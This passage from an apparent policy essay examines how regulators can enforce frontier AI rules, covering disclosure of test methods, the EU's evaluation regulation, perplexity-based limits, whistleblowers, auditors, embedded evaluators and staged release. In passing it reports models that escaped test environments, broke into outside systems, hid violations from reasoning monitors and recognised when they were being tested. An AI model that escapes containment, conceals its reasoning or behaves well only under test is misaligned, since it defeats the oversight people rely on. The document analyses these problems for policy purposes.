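As in the fish markets, the penalty applied to what an overseer could see, so the fall in visible violations overstated the overall fall, judging by the evidence on hidden ones. The mechanism was different because training changes a model directly, and the model does not have to understand the penalty or intend to hide anything. A company's managers can decide whether to comply, and its employees can tell a regulator if the managers decide not to. Google's result is therefore weak evidence about how developers will respond to enforcement, but it gives regulators a direct reason to be cautious about using a model's written reasoning as evidence of what the model did.

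## How much should a regulator reveal about its methods?

Volkswagen, the Chilean fish sellers and probably some American polluters exploited what they knew about how the authorities checked them. A regulator could make evasion harder by keeping its methods secret. But companies need some of that information to comply with a rule and to defend themselves when the regulator is wrong.

A regulator can disclose some parts of its method and not others. Suppose a rule requires Alder to contain its models during cybersecurity tests. The regulator could publish the rule but not the measure it uses to judge compliance, such as how often a model breaks out of a test environment. It could publish the measure but not the particular environments and tasks it will use. It could also withhold when it will run the test and who made it suspect Alder, perhaps an engineer who sent it a log.

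| What the regulator could reveal | Why a company might need it | How a company could misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | To know what it has to do | Describe its conduct so that it falls outside the rule |
| The measure | To check itself and fix problems early | Improve the number without improving safety |
| The test items | To show that a bad result was a mistake | Prepare the model for those items only |
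| The timing | To have staff and records ready | Behave well on the day |
| The source | To challenge the evidence | Cut off or punish the source |

A regulator has to publish the rule, so the rule must still work when companies know exactly what it covers. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose a definition of the work that would count toward limits on the computing power companies use to make AI more capable. They want the limits to hold even if companies relabel their activities, so they would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. Counting everything a company does would be simplest, but it would prevent companies from using their remaining computing power for safety research.

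### The case for disclosure

Companies that want to comply need to know what the regulator expects. If Alder knew it had to contain its models but not how the regulator would judge containment, it might spend heavily on the wrong safeguards.

An accused company also has to be able to respond to the evidence against it. In the earlier example of a check with a 5% false-positive rate, 49 of the 65 flagged companies had done nothing wrong. Each of them could probably find the mistake if the regulator showed it the test and the result, but could do little more than deny the accusation if it saw only the regulator's conclusion.

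Disclosure can deter violations too. The developer with €20 billion in turnover breaks the rule if it thinks its chance of paying the fine is below 25%. If the true chance is 40% but the developer believes it is 10%, publishing the true figure would deter it. A regulator whose true figure is 10% would rather say nothing, but companies may then infer from its silence that the chance is low. A regulator can publish its detection rate without explaining its method, and companies will find the figure more credible if an outside body has confirmed it.

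Secrecy also makes arbitrary decisions easier. If nobody outside the agency knows how it chooses companies or what counts as a failure, an official could test one company every month and excuse another for political reasons. Secrecy also prevents outside researchers from correcting the mistakes that honest officials make in designing their methods.

### The case for secrecy

The strongest reasons for secrecy apply to test items and sources. A developer can prepare a model for items it has seen, and published items also become less useful over time even if no one cheats. MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, came out in 2020, when the best model scored 43.9%. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Errors in the questions make it hard to score much above 93%, so the test can no longer distinguish between strong models.

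Keeping test items secret places a fairly small burden on an honest company, because the company can write its own tests if it knows the rule and the measure. The burden is much greater if the regulator keeps the rule or the measure secret.

A source is harder to replace than a test. If Alder works out which engineer sent the log, the regulator loses that engineer's help, and other employees see the consequences of talking to the regulator. Removing the engineer's name may not hide their identity if only three people could open the log.

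### What the EU tells a company, and when

The EU was open about its procedures. The European Commission published draft rules for evaluating models and imposing fines, and took comments from March 12 to April 9, 2026, according to CMS. The final version, Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, sets out what a company can learn at each stage of a case.

| Stage | What the company learns |
|---|---|
| The Commission requests access to a model | The technical means, components, conditions and deadline |
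| The Commission evaluates the model | Possibly nothing about the questions it asks |
| The Commission issues preliminary findings | The findings and every document they mention, with confidential parts removed |
| The company asks for the rest of the file | Its named outside advisers can see it without redactions but cannot pass it on |
| Any stage | No right to see the internal documents of the Commission, its Scientific Panel or national authorities |

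Article 2(3) allows the Commission to make a developer turn off any logging that could record the Commission's access to the model, as far as this is necessary for the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Otherwise, the developer could read every test question in the logs, learn what worries the Commission and train the next version of the model on the answers.

Turning off the logs has drawbacks. If the Commission reports that a model gave a dangerous answer, the developer has no record of its own to check this against, so the Commission must keep a complete one. Developers also use logs to detect intruders, which matters more when an evaluation gives outsiders access to model weights. And the Commission has to trust that the developer has turned the logs off, unless its experts can check the developer's computers.

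The developer can still infer something from the request for access. If the Commission asks to inspect the infrastructure that hosts a model, it is probably concerned about containment. Developers may also object to an outside expert they consider insufficiently independent or qualified, and the expert's specialism gives them another clue.

Article 8 is mainly about fairness to the accused. A company can ask for the file only after the Commission has notified it of preliminary findings, so it cannot use the file to follow an investigation while evidence is still coming in. It then has at least 21 days to respond, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. Outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can examine the unredacted file for the company, but they must sign terms that forbid them to share the contents with the company. An adviser who takes a job with the company or a competitor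 during the investigation, or within three years of its end, must tell the Commission and confirm that they no longer have access to the documents, although they will still remember what they read.

Suppose the Commission finds that Alder's model escaped in 30 of 100 test runs. Alder has no right to see the memo explaining why officials chose to test the model, or notes on tests they considered and dropped. Alder would have a good argument for seeing the tests behind the 30 failures, since it could hardly answer the finding without them. The regulation does not specify whether test items count as internal documents, and even if they do, the Commission may disclose whatever it needs to prove a violation. A test may lose much of its secrecy the first time the Commission relies on it in a contested case.

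Sources get less protection than tests. Under Article 9, anyone who volunteers a document agrees that the Commission may grant access to it under Article 8. The Commission can withhold a document even from the outside advisers, but only in exceptional circumstances, when the likely harm to the person who supplied it outweighs the company's need to see it. An engineer at Alder who is thinking of sending the log cannot know in advance whether the Commission would withhold it.

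### The disclosure dilemma

Governments face a similar problem when they catch each other breaking international rules. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue that states often want to reveal intelligence about violations but hold back because the evidence could expose how they got it. A photograph can reveal a satellite's capabilities, and a quoted conversation can reveal that the accuser was eavesdropping. The violator then blocks that way of gathering intelligence, and the accuser loses a source it may need for something more important.

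One proposal is an international organisation that can keep secrets. A state gives it intelligence in confidence, and the organisation analyses the material and acts on it without circulating it. The argument is unusual because scholars have traditionally valued international organisations for making information public.

Carnegie and Carson tested this theory on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Using new data on intelligence disclosures and all known cases of nuclear proliferation, they found that as the agency became better at protecting intelligence, its members shared more of it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. The result fits the theory, but other changes may have contributed to the fall, such as a protocol adopted in 1997 that gave inspectors wider access in the countries that accepted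 it.

Confidential intelligence is also of limited use if inspectors can't get access to the site. Israel bombed a suspected reactor in Syria in September 2007, and the United States made its intelligence about the site public the following April. IAEA inspectors visited once, in 2008. According to Schulte, in *Uncovering Syria’s Covert Reactor*, the agency's director general reported in August 2009 that Syria's refusal to cooperate had "severely impeded" the investigation. Better protection for secrets might have brought the agency the evidence while the building was still standing, but it would not have made Syria grant inspectors access.

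States that supply intelligence to an organisation that verifies agreements gain quiet influence over whom it investigates, and outsiders cannot easily check its reasons. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, sees risks for both the intelligence agencies and the verifying organisations, but concludes that sharing intelligence is critical to effective arms control. Openness also has risks. In *The Spotlight’s Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson argue that publicising violations can weaken a rule by showing how many states break it and by making each violation look more threatening to others. They also argue that enforcers who understand this publicise violations selectively.

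An international agreement to limit AI training would face the same dilemma. A government might learn of a secret training run from an employee, an intercepted message or access to the developer's computers, and publishing the proof could cut off the source. An international body could use the tip to choose a data centre to inspect, and then accuse the violator using only what its own inspectors found.

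That approach would be harder with AI than with nuclear material. Inspectors can find traces of uranium long after a plant has closed, but a developer can copy a model to other machines and erase the original. The body would have to inspect soon after a tip, and the timing could help the violator identify the source. It would also hold both companies' trade secrets and governments' intelligence, which would attract spies. Few governments can gather good intelligence on AI development, and those few could pass on evidence against rivals but withhold evidence against allies. The body would depend less on these governments if it had the right to inspect sites at random.

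### OpenAI's proposal for a public limit

In late 2026, two leading AI developers argued publicly about what could go wrong if companies based a limit on one published number. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Developers usually report its logarithm, which is the same as pretraining loss. With the usual natural logarithm, a log-perplexity of 0.90 means that the model typically gives the correct next token (a word or part of one) a probability of about 41%, and 0.70 means about 50%.

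Manheim (2026) quotes Pachocki, who expected further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross one until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specified milestone. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for agreed limits on November 30, with safeguards in place before each step up.

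OpenAI published the scores of 13 models on its own code, which it had kept out of their training data. Outsiders could see the measure and the results without seeing the test items. Using these scores, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025. Pachocki acknowledged that the scores also gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position.

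Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. The first is that loss measures a model before reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards. The table shows OpenAI's losses beside Anthropic's own scores for overall capability, as reported in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026).

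| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit set at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss indicates its likely minimum capability, but not its maximum.

Kaplan's other two objections concern how companies would respond. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Kaplan thinks a developer could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. A limit on pretraining alone could also push developers towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents. A developer could shift to reinforcement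 learning openly while obeying the limit, so no inspection would find a violation.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, also think developers could game the measure. They expect auditors to notice crude tricks by reading the training code and data, but see a grey area where a new training method worsens the score for legitimate reasons. They add that Pachocki named nobody to settle such disputes. They still support the proposal because developers could amend the standard as its faults became clear.

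A model's loss per token depends on how it splits text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 90. The first splits the passage into 100 tokens and scores 0.90, while the second splits it into 130 and scores 0.69. A limit that stops models scoring below 0.70 would stop only the second. Manheim observes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so comparing loss per token would put Anthropic much closer to any limit. Anthropic therefore has a commercial reason to oppose such a limit, although this doesn't affect the figures in the table. Measuring loss per character would remove the distortion.

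Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as at the frontier of such models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same were true of the leading developers' models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

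Keeping the measure secret would not solve these problems. Perplexity would still not capture reinforcement learning, and developers cannot agree to stop at a limit they don't know. Publishing the measure also let critics find several faults within two weeks, before any company had to comply. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), listed two of the main faults but still considered the data highly useful and urged every frontier developer to publish its scores.

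The exchange does give regulators a reason not to rely on a single measure. Besides loss, Kaplan wants to track overall capability after training, the ability to evade safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. If a developer shifted its effort to reinforcement learning, the change would then probably show up on another measure. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily build a shared dataset for testing every company, and developers could not prepare for the tests if the third party kept the dataset private.

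Compute thresholds are an older example of a limit that depends on one public number. Faisal reports that, according to Anthropic, most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations in training, far less than outsiders had assumed. If California counts compute the same way, those models fall below SB 53's threshold, even though some of them advanced the frontier. The low figure could be due to better algorithms rather than an attempt to avoid the law.

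### Revealing part of the method

If a regulator inspects at random times, it can publish everything about its methods except the date of the next inspection. This works best when a company could otherwise improve its behaviour only for the day it is checked, as polluters may have done around the six-day monitors. The Commission can make only limited use of random timing, because its requests for access to a model must include a deadline, which gives the developer some warning. But the Commission could pick a random date from the past year and ask for that day's records, since the developer can no longer change what it did then. Random timing doesn't help if the model itself can recognise when it is being tested.

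Rotating the test items deals with preparation more directly. Suppose a regulator has a secret bank of 1,000 items and draws 100 at random for each inspection. A developer that records them all will have seen 10% of the bank after one inspection and about 41% after five. If the regulator retires each item after use, nothing repeats, but the bank is empty after ten inspections. A regulator that inspects five developers once a year would use it up in two years. Turning off the developer's logs lets the regulator reuse items for longer.

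Rotation also makes results harder to compare. If Alder's model fails 12% of one set and 8% of the next, the model may have improved or the second set may have been easier. The regulator can repeat a few items to tell the difference, but the developer may have learned them.

A regulator can protect a source by delaying action. Suppose a source would help the regulator prevent €50 million of harm over the coming years. If the regulator acts at once, there is an 80% chance that the company will identify the source. After three months, when more people have seen the same documents, the chance falls to 20%. Waiting therefore prevents an average of €30 million of harm, so it is worthwhile if the violation causes less than €10 million of harm a month in the meantime. A regulator could not justify the delay if the harm might be catastrophic.

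The law usually gives a regulator time for a short delay. Under Article 10 of the EU regulation, the Commission can impose a fine up to five years after a violation ends, and steps such as an information request restart the period, up to a total of ten years. But other developers learn nothing from a case while the regulator waits, so the delay also postpones deterrence.

Confidential review lets outside experts check the regulator's whole method, including the items and the sources. The EU allows such review by independent experts, who can evaluate a model for the Commission, and by advisers, who can examine the file for the company. Kaplan proposes placing auditors inside developers, where they could verify figures for models that outsiders cannot use. The public still has to trust the reviewers, as METR's readers had to when Anthropic redacted much of the evidence.

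Reviewers who are both informed and independent may be hard to find. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. It does not have to reject people with such ties, and a strict ban could exclude many of the people who know frontier models best, because they usually learned about them by working with a developer.

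## How can rules be enforced when company reports are not enough?

An outside expert who reviews a developer's files can check only what the developer recorded and handed over. Regulators therefore also need sources that management does not control, and they gain most by combining them. Suppose a whistleblower channel and an outside auditor would each reveal 20% of violations. Neither alone would deter the developer with €20 billion in turnover, which complies only if it sees at least a 25% chance of paying the fine. Together they would reveal 36% if each detects violations independently of the other. If both rely on the same incomplete records, the combined figure could stay near 20%.

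| Source | What it can show | What it misses | Who bears the cost | How companies may adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers | What staff knew, and when | Problems that nobody inside has noticed | Mainly the whistleblower, who risks a career | Let fewer people see sensitive work |
| Outside auditors | Whether a company follows its own procedures | Anything outside the agreed scope | Usually the company | Choose a lenient auditor or a narrow scope |
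| Evaluators inside companies | Training and internal use as they happen | What staff do not tell them | The company or the evaluator's donors | Restrict access or end the arrangement |
| Cloud providers | Who rents enough chips to train a large model | Developers' own data centres, and what the chips are computing | The provider and its customers | Use several providers |
| Protected incident reports | Accidents and near misses | Deliberate violations | Usually the government | Report small incidents to gain protection |

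### Whistleblowers

The EU AI Office's whistleblower tool lets people report a suspected breach of the AI Act without going through the developer. They can stay anonymous and still answer the office's follow-up questions. Since August 2026, the EU's general law on whistleblowers has also protected people who report breaches of the Act. The protections in California's SB 53 are narrower, covering employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer at Alder who only wrote code with the in-house model would have to rely on the state's general employment law.

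Even a short report can solve the circular problem that Kwon and Casper describe, because the AI Office can learn from it that a model exists and what staff call it. The office can then ask for the records by name.

The chance of such a report depends heavily on how many people know about the violation. Suppose each of Alder's forty engineers has a 2% chance of reporting it, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one reports it is then 55%. If Alder lets only five people see the work, the chance drops to 10%. If fear halves each engineer's chance to 1%, the chance of a report from the group of forty falls to 33%. AI may also reduce the number of potential witnesses as it takes over more of the research.

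It can also be hard to tell whether a company has punished someone for raising concerns. Suppose Alder fires an engineer who described the in-house model to an outside evaluator. Alder says it fired the engineer for breaking its confidentiality policy, but the engineer says it was for raising concerns.

Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality policy while trying to inform an evaluator. Outsiders cannot tell without Alder's records. Other employees will still decide for themselves what is safe to say, which affects how many reports a regulator receives. A law could remove some of the doubt by listing the officials and evaluators staff may talk to and the subjects they may discuss, regardless of their contracts.

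Rewards could offset some of the risk to whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. A similar share of SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation would be at most $300,000, a small sum for someone who might lose a career at a frontier developer. But a tenth of a €600 million fine under the AI Act would be €60 million. In Bova and colleagues' model, bounties failed because auditors stopped investing in good tools once companies behaved. Employees can notice a violation without such an investment, so that problem applies less to whistleblower rewards, though large rewards could attract false reports.

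### Outside auditors

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. In September, they signed a voluntary accord with President Trump covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord set no dates, but the White House announced five on December 3, all listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

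| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

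According to a Reuters report published by The Jerusalem Post as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere would fit that description, so an auditor could usefully check whether a developer's test environments can contain its models.

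However, a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. Stan notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies will also write the minimum standards themselves, and an auditor who checks a company against weak standards may find no problems.

An auditor whom the company chooses and pays also has a reason to be lenient. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a remedy in Gujarat, India, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. Those auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors then reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted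 less.

AI regulators could copy most of this by charging every developer a fee and assigning the auditors themselves. Rechecking an audit would be harder than measuring a chimney again, because the model may have changed since the first audit. With so few qualified auditors, random assignment might also mean choosing between two or three organisations, some of which already work for the developer.

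### Evaluators inside companies

An auditor who arrives after a model is finished can miss what happened while the company was building it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face incident, because those problems arose much earlier in development. Such tests also reveal little about a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model, and models may detect that they are being tested. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, has an interest in the conclusion because it has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

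Embedded evaluators work inside a developer for long periods with roughly the same access as employees. In September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that every frontier developer accept them. The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to accepting them without waiting for other companies.

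By mid-October, six METR employees had moved into Anthropic's offices. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they had company equipment and could use internal tools. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto publication of their conclusions but can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

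OpenAI has not gone as far. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access in September, and on November 16 the company signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research and METR. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise. OpenAI described the arrangement as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise.

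The comparison with banks is misleading in one important respect, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to withdraw from work on Anthropic.

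That criticism is right about authority but undervalues what METR found. Its staff discovered that Anthropic's public risk report understated how fast the company was improving its models, which no official had noticed. They could do this only because Anthropic had agreed to show them the private version.

Six evaluators at each of five frontier developers would come to thirty people, nearly as many as the 36 in the AI Office's evaluation unit. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially. Funding them through a charge on all developers, as in the auditing proposal above, would meet that condition better than donations, which may not last.

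A company would struggle to behave well only on inspection day if evaluators were there all year. Evaluators would still depend on conversations with staff, so legal protection for employees who speak up matters here too. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the arrangement may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. It proposes that developers make specific safety claims and that evaluators try to disprove them and publish the results. An evaluator could check a specific claim such as "our monitoring covers every internal use."

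In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed writing embedded evaluators into law. The law would also require risk assessments and outside testing, let the government block risky training, and make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Embedded evaluators would be well placed to check that developers waited, because a breach would not be visible from outside the company. They could also criticise the developer without worrying about losing access, because they would have a legal right to be there.

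### Customer checks by cloud providers

Companies that rent out computing power know things about training that a developer might not report. In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. A similar duty could cover domestic customers.

A large training run stands out in a provider's records. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a run of 10^26 operations keeps 30,000 chips busy for about three months. Few customers rent that many for so long. But the records might not show whether the customer is training a model or running one for millions of users, and they would not show what the model can do.

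This source will become less accurate as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold in a year, 3,000 chips could do the same job in three months. The provider would then have to flag many more customers, most of them harmless. A customer could also divide its work among several providers, none of which would see the whole run. A regulator could add up the records from all of them, but only if each provider had identified who ultimately controlled the account.

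The biggest gap in customer checks is that some of the most capable developers have their own data centres. Google, for example, trains frontier models and rents out chips, so it would be reporting on itself. Other providers have invested in the developers they serve and would lose money if a regulator stopped a training run. Customer checks are therefore more useful for finding developers a regulator doesn't know about than for supervising the ones it does.

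### Incident reports with protection

The reporting duties in SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover serious incidents but give a company little reason to look for less serious ones. American aviation has a separate system for those. Pilots and other staff can send confidential reports of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing what it learns. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates the industry, pays for the system and generally imposes no penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. Crimes and accidents do not qualify for this protection.

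Pilots trust the system partly because NASA cannot fine them. An AI version could send reports to a technical body instead of the regulator. That body could have told other developers about the RubyGems escape two months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, giving them time to check their own test environments. The regulator would lose some evidence for penalties, but it would learn which kinds of failure were common and could direct its inspections accordingly.

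A developer has a financial reason to report its own violation only if the penalty for reporting is lower than the fine it expects from staying silent. Suppose it would be fined €100 million if the regulator discovered an escape, and it thinks the chance of discovery is 20%. Its expected fine is then €20 million, so it will report only if the reduced penalty is below that, a discount of more than 80%. If whistleblowers and auditors raise the chance to 50%, a penalty of just under €50 million is enough. Better detection therefore lets a regulator obtain voluntary reports while giving up less of the fine.

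Companies could misuse the protection by reporting a small part of a problem before an inspector finds the rest. A regulator can limit this by protecting only what the report fully describes. It can also refuse protection when the same failure happens again, since the first report shows the company knew about it.

### Registration

Better sources help a regulator prove a violation, but a regulator can also choose rules that need less proof. For example, it can enforce a registration rule just by checking whether a model appears on a list, without judging how dangerous the model is.

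New York's register will hold the names of large frontier developers. A fuller register could require developers to list each large model before training starts, with the planned compute, the location of the chips and the intended uses, including internal ones. An engineer who reported that Alder had an unlisted model above the threshold would then be describing a violation, whether or not Alder's trial with forty engineers counted as "extensive" use.

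Registration causes almost no delay if the developer only has to notify the regulator. Requiring it for harmless models by mistake is also cheap. If developers had to register 1,000 harmless models at €5,000 each, the total would be €5 million, the cost of two and a half inspections in the earlier inspection game. A legislature can therefore set a lower threshold for registration than for a safety test, which leaves more room for training to become more efficient before dangerous models fall below the threshold.

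A register doesn't show which companies have failed to register, so the regulator would have to compare it with other sources, such as cloud providers' lists of customers renting thousands of chips. Developers could also register one model and then retrain it into several different ones, so the rule would need to define when a modified version counts as new. A developer whose models change every day would have some room to interpret that definition in its own favour.

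### Approval before release

Normally a regulator must prove that a company broke a rule, so weak evidence helps the company. Requiring approval before release reverses this, because a developer that cannot show its model is safe enough has to wait. According to *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026), supporters argue that developers should carry the risk of demonstrating compliance because they know more about their models than regulators do. The power to refuse approval can also help regulators get information that an ordinary investigation does not. For example, Volkswagen admitted to its test-detecting software only after American regulators refused to approve its next diesel models.

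Delay is the most visible cost of review. In the earlier example of a model with a 10% chance of being dangerous, a test that caught 80% of dangerous models was worth $66.5 million. Suppose each month of review costs society $10 million when the model is safe. About 81% of the models in the example are safe and pass the test, so a month of review costs $8.1 million on average. The review is worthwhile if it takes less than about eight months.

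The United States has debated much shorter periods. Under President Trump's executive order of June 2026, officials can examine a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. An earlier draft, since rejected, allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). PPC Land reports that Trump was due to sign the draft in May but delayed after the industry objected.

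| Length of review | Cost of delay | Net value if the test finds 80% | Net value if the test finds 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | $4 million | $63 million | $23 million |
| 30 days | $8 million | $58 million | $18 million |
| 90 days | $24 million | $42 million | $2 million |

With these figures, the quality of the test matters more than the choice between 14 and 90 days. The table assumes that a longer review finds nothing extra, which is unlikely if evaluators need time to learn how a model behaves. It also assumes that officials can stop a model that fails. If they have access to the model but can't stop it, the review helps only if the developer chooses to act on the findings.

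*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) criticises a system in which a developer must argue convincingly that a model will not cause harm or escape human control, and auditors can halt development if they are not persuaded. Westover's main objection concerns the quality of the evidence, since nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make such a case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Westover argues that auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under heavy pressure to let progress continue. Dangerous models would probably pass with official approval, and auditors might also treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety.

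Westover also points out that a model can do harm without being released, for example if someone steals it. An approval rule could discourage a developer from releasing models or running difficult tests on them, and the public would then know less about what AI can do.

Yet a long review would also be harmful if safety is so hard to demonstrate, since regulators would refuse many safe models. Westover accepts that approval might delay AI for too long and let an adversary get ahead, but treats this as a smaller problem. Among other stopgaps, Westover suggests banning developers from using any model made in the last six months for AI research. Officials would only need to know when the developer made the model and what staff used it for, not how dangerous it was. To find out what staff used it for, they would need evaluators inside the company.

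### Staged release

Approval works badly when nobody has good evidence about a model, and a staged release can produce some. The developer first gives the model to a limited number of users. The regulator then uses the results to decide whether to allow a wider release or order a withdrawal.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, work out when this is better than making developers pay for the harm they cause. In their economic model, neither the regulator nor the developer knows how harmful an AI system will be, but developers are generally more optimistic. A trial with more people is more likely to produce useful information, but it also does more harm if the system turns out to be unsafe.

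An example with invented figures shows how to choose the size of a trial. The regulator thinks an AI system has a 50% chance of being safe. Each user gains €2 if it is safe and costs society €22 if it isn't. The average loss is €10 per user, so the regulator would not allow a full release to 100 million people. But if it learned that the system was safe, it could allow the release, and users would gain €200 million. Since there is a 50% chance of that, the information is worth €100 million on average. Suppose a trial with ten million users is certain to give an answer, and in smaller trials the chance of an answer rises with the square root of the number of users.

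| Users in the trial | Chance of an answer | Value of the information | Expected loss during the trial | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 32% | €32 million | €10 million | €22 million |
| 2.5 million | 50% | €50 million | €25 million | €25 million |
| 5 million | 71% | €71 million | €50 million | €21 million |
| 10 million | 100% | €100 million | €100 million | 0 |

The best trial has 2.5 million users, even though it has only a 50% chance of giving an answer. Without an answer, the regulator keeps the system off the wider market because the average user would still do more harm than good.

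Making the developer pay for any harm would not achieve the same result. A developer that puts the chance of danger at 5% instead of 50% expects a gain of €0.80 per user even after paying for all the damage, so it would release the system to everyone, even though the regulator would expect a loss of €1 billion. The regulator could correct for this by charging optimistic developers more, but it can't observe what developers believe, and they would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. A disaster may also cost more than the developer can pay.

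A limit on the number of users avoids the problem. Any developer more optimistic than the regulator wants at least 2.5 million users, so the regulator can set the same limit for all of them without knowing what they believe. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that a trial followed by a decision to approve or withdraw gives the best possible result in their model. They think liability performs well when developers know much more than regulators but the two broadly agree about the risks. Amodei wants both regulation and liability. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his argument that compliance with an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits.

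A trial is useful only if the regulator can still act on the result. If a developer publishes a model's weights, people who have downloaded them can keep using the model whatever the regulator decides. Guerreiro and colleagues find that the regulator should decide on an irreversible release at the start, by comparing its expected benefits and harms, and in the example it would refuse.

Anthropic has already voluntarily released one model in stages. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos to a small group of trusted partners, including big technology companies and banks, and by June it had added another 150 organisations, Fortune (2026) reported. But large companies and banks are probably more careful than typical users, and much more careful than criminals. A trial with them could reveal technical faults but would show little about how other people might misuse the model.

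Some of the model's other assumptions fit frontier AI poorly. It assumes that harm rises in proportion to the number of users, but a single person with a sufficiently dangerous AI model might cause a catastrophe. It also assumes that everyone sees the results of the trial, but a real developer holds most of the data and could describe it favourably. Some harms may not appear until long after the trial. Guerreiro and colleagues also warn that large companies may influence the rules, that social harm is hard to measure, and that the cost of compliance could discourage innovation.

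### Rules that companies can pass by mixing models

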